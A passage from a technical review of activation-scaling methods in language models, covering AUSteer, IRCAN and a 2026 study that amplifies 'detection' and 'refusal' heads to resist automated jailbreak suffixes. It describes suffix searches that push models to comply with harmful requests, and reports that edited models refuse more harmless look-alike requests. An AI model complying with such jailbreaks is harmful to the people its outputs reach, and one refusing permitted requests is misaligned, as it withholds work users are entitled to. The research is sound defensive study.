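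In one head of this model, Feng and colleagues compared steering the whole head with steering one dimension at a time, using yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. The unmodified model scored 70.5%. Steering all 128 dimensions with an earlier method, SADI, gave 73.7%, and steering the best single dimension gave 74.5%. Steering four helpful dimensions together did better still, and adding two harmful ones lowered the score. This shows that a head can contain both helpful and harmful dimensions, but it is only weak evidence that steering one dimension can beat steering the whole head. The best dimension was chosen from about 32, and its 0.8-point advantage is about as large as the standard error of one score on the 3,270 test questions.

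Their method, AUSteer, chooses dimensions from pairs of texts that join the same question to a correct and an incorrect answer. For dimension $i$, let $r_i^+$ be the share of pairs in which its activation is higher for the correct answer, and $r_i^-$ the share in which it is lower. The dimensions with the largest shares are the most discriminative. AUSteer multiplies each chosen activation by

$$1 + \alpha r_i^+ \quad \text{if } r_i^+ > r_i^-, \qquad 1 - \alpha r_i^- \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

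With α = 50, a dimension that is higher for the correct answer in 90% of pairs is multiplied by 46, and one that is lower in 90% is multiplied by −44. Feng and colleagues write that the rule preserves the sign of an activation, but with the values of α they used, it does so only for dimensions that are higher for the correct answer. The rule also has the same weakness as IRCAN. If an activation is −1 for correct answers and −2 for incorrect ones, it counts as higher for correct answers, but multiplying it by 46 makes it far more negative.

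AUSteer works nevertheless. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of common sense and arithmetic, with at most 100 dimensions scaled:

| Model | Unmodified | SADI on whole heads | AUSteer on heads | AUSteer on feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 56.0 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 78.2 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

Both sublayers respond to selective scaling, and which responds better depends on the model. Most of the gain comes from the choice of dimensions. In Gemma2-9B, applying the method to random dimensions of the feed-forward outputs gave only 79.1%.

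Feng and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions in Llama2-7B-Chat, searching for the best strength each time. The test was COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event:

| Dimensions scaled | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.8 |
| Under 100 | 82.8 |
| 200 | 77.2 |
| 500 | 73.2 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 |
| 10,000 | 70.4 |

Scaling all 131,072 dimensions also failed to beat the unmodified model. Feng and colleagues conclude that broad scaling makes performance worse, but the difference between 70.8% and 70.4% is two answers out of 500. Their results better support the conclusion that broad scaling brings no benefit at any strength they tried. Even when every dimension is scaled, each has its own multiplier, and some multipliers are negative, so the scaling isn't uniform.

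In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) aimed to make models more resistant to prompts designed to defeat their safety training. They compared 51 pairs of requests that differ only in a word that makes one of them harmful, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a model. From these pairs they identified detection heads, which attend to the harmful word, and refusal heads, whose outputs point in the direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers. They used the same direction to find "safety neurons" in the feed-forward layers.

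Their usual setting doubles the output weights of the top 3% of heads of each type and, in some models, multiplies those of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. They then ran a new automated search for suffixes that would make the edited models comply with harmful requests. The average share of safe responses over six models was 43.2% for the original models and 70.7% for the edited ones, going by the separate scores. (Chu and colleagues give the second figure as 69.7%.)

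They also varied the share of heads scaled and the multiplier without changing any neurons. The next table shows the share of safe responses, averaged from the six models' separate results, when both types of head have the same multiplier. The average for the unmodified models is 42.2%.

| Multiplier | Top 1% of heads | Top 3% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.5 | 74.0 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 39.2 | 22.0 |
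| 4 | 41.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

Scaling more heads helps at a multiplier of 2 but hurts at 3, and at 4 the wider selections destroy most of the original resistance. A method that seems too coarse at one strength may therefore work at a lower one.

The size of the total change offers a partial explanation. Suppose that $n$ heads have outputs of length 1 in perpendicular directions. Multiplying them all by α changes the sum by a vector of length

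$$(\alpha - 1)\sqrt{n}.$$

Tripling the number of heads increases this length by a factor of about 1.7, while raising the multiplier from 2 to 4 triples it. This fits the finding that doubling 3% of heads works far better than quadrupling 1%. The difference in length can't explain Feng and colleagues' results, because they searched for a suitable strength at each breadth and the benefit still disappeared. The added dimensions in their experiments were probably less relevant to the task.

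Chu and colleagues vary the number of heads at a fixed strength, but they stop at 5% of heads, far short of a whole sublayer. A direct test of uniformity would rank the heads in one layer and multiply by the same α the output of the best head, then the best two, and so on up to all of them. The last step would be Yuan and colleagues' intervention. To separate uniformity from the size of the change, the test would also need a second series that lowers α as heads are added, so that the change to the residual stream always has the same norm.

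### What selection costs

Multiplying the whole stream requires choosing a layer and a factor, and CaLE can choose the layer without labels. Selective methods usually need more information about the task. IRCAN needs the correct answer to each example to compute its scores. UniBias uses 20 labelled examples per class, although about twice as many unlabelled ones can replace them. Feng and colleagues used up to 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers per task and found that 300 to 500 worked nearly as well. They also had to tune the strength and the number of dimensions for each task.

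Many of the tests have restricted formats. UniBias chooses among fixed labels. Stoehr and colleagues used prompts of equal length with one-token answers, because each multiplier applies to one position in the prompt. They later made the multipliers a learned function of the activations, which allowed prompts of different lengths. Shi and colleagues used only synthetic datasets and left long documents and retrieved text for future work.

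Yuan and colleagues argue that neuron reweighting works only with predefined formats such as simple facts or multiple-choice questions. Their results on StrategyQA, which has longer contexts, partly support this, but the claim is too broad. IRCAN left Llama2-7B's accuracy unchanged at 80.4% and slightly lowered that of Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, while amplifying the residual stream improved all three. However, IRCAN raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 85.9% to 87.0%, and it had worked well on NQ-Swap.

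Selected components also don't always transfer between tasks. Feng and colleagues found very little overlap between the dimensions that AUSteer chose for different tasks. Biased heads may transfer better. When Zhou and colleagues removed one common set of heads instead of choosing them separately for each task, the average over six tasks rose from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% for the full method.

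Editing a small selection of heads or neurons can still have large side effects. With IRCAN, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.7% to 36.9% for Llama3-8B and from 23.1% to 12.4% for Llama2-13B. Shi and colleagues nonetheless report that IRCAN rarely affects general ability, and the average changes are small for most models. Among the models that Chu and colleagues edited, accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by about 2 points on average, but Llama2-7B-Chat's perplexity rose from 11.6 to 18.4. Five of the six models also refused more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on these requests rose from 31.6% to 48.3%.
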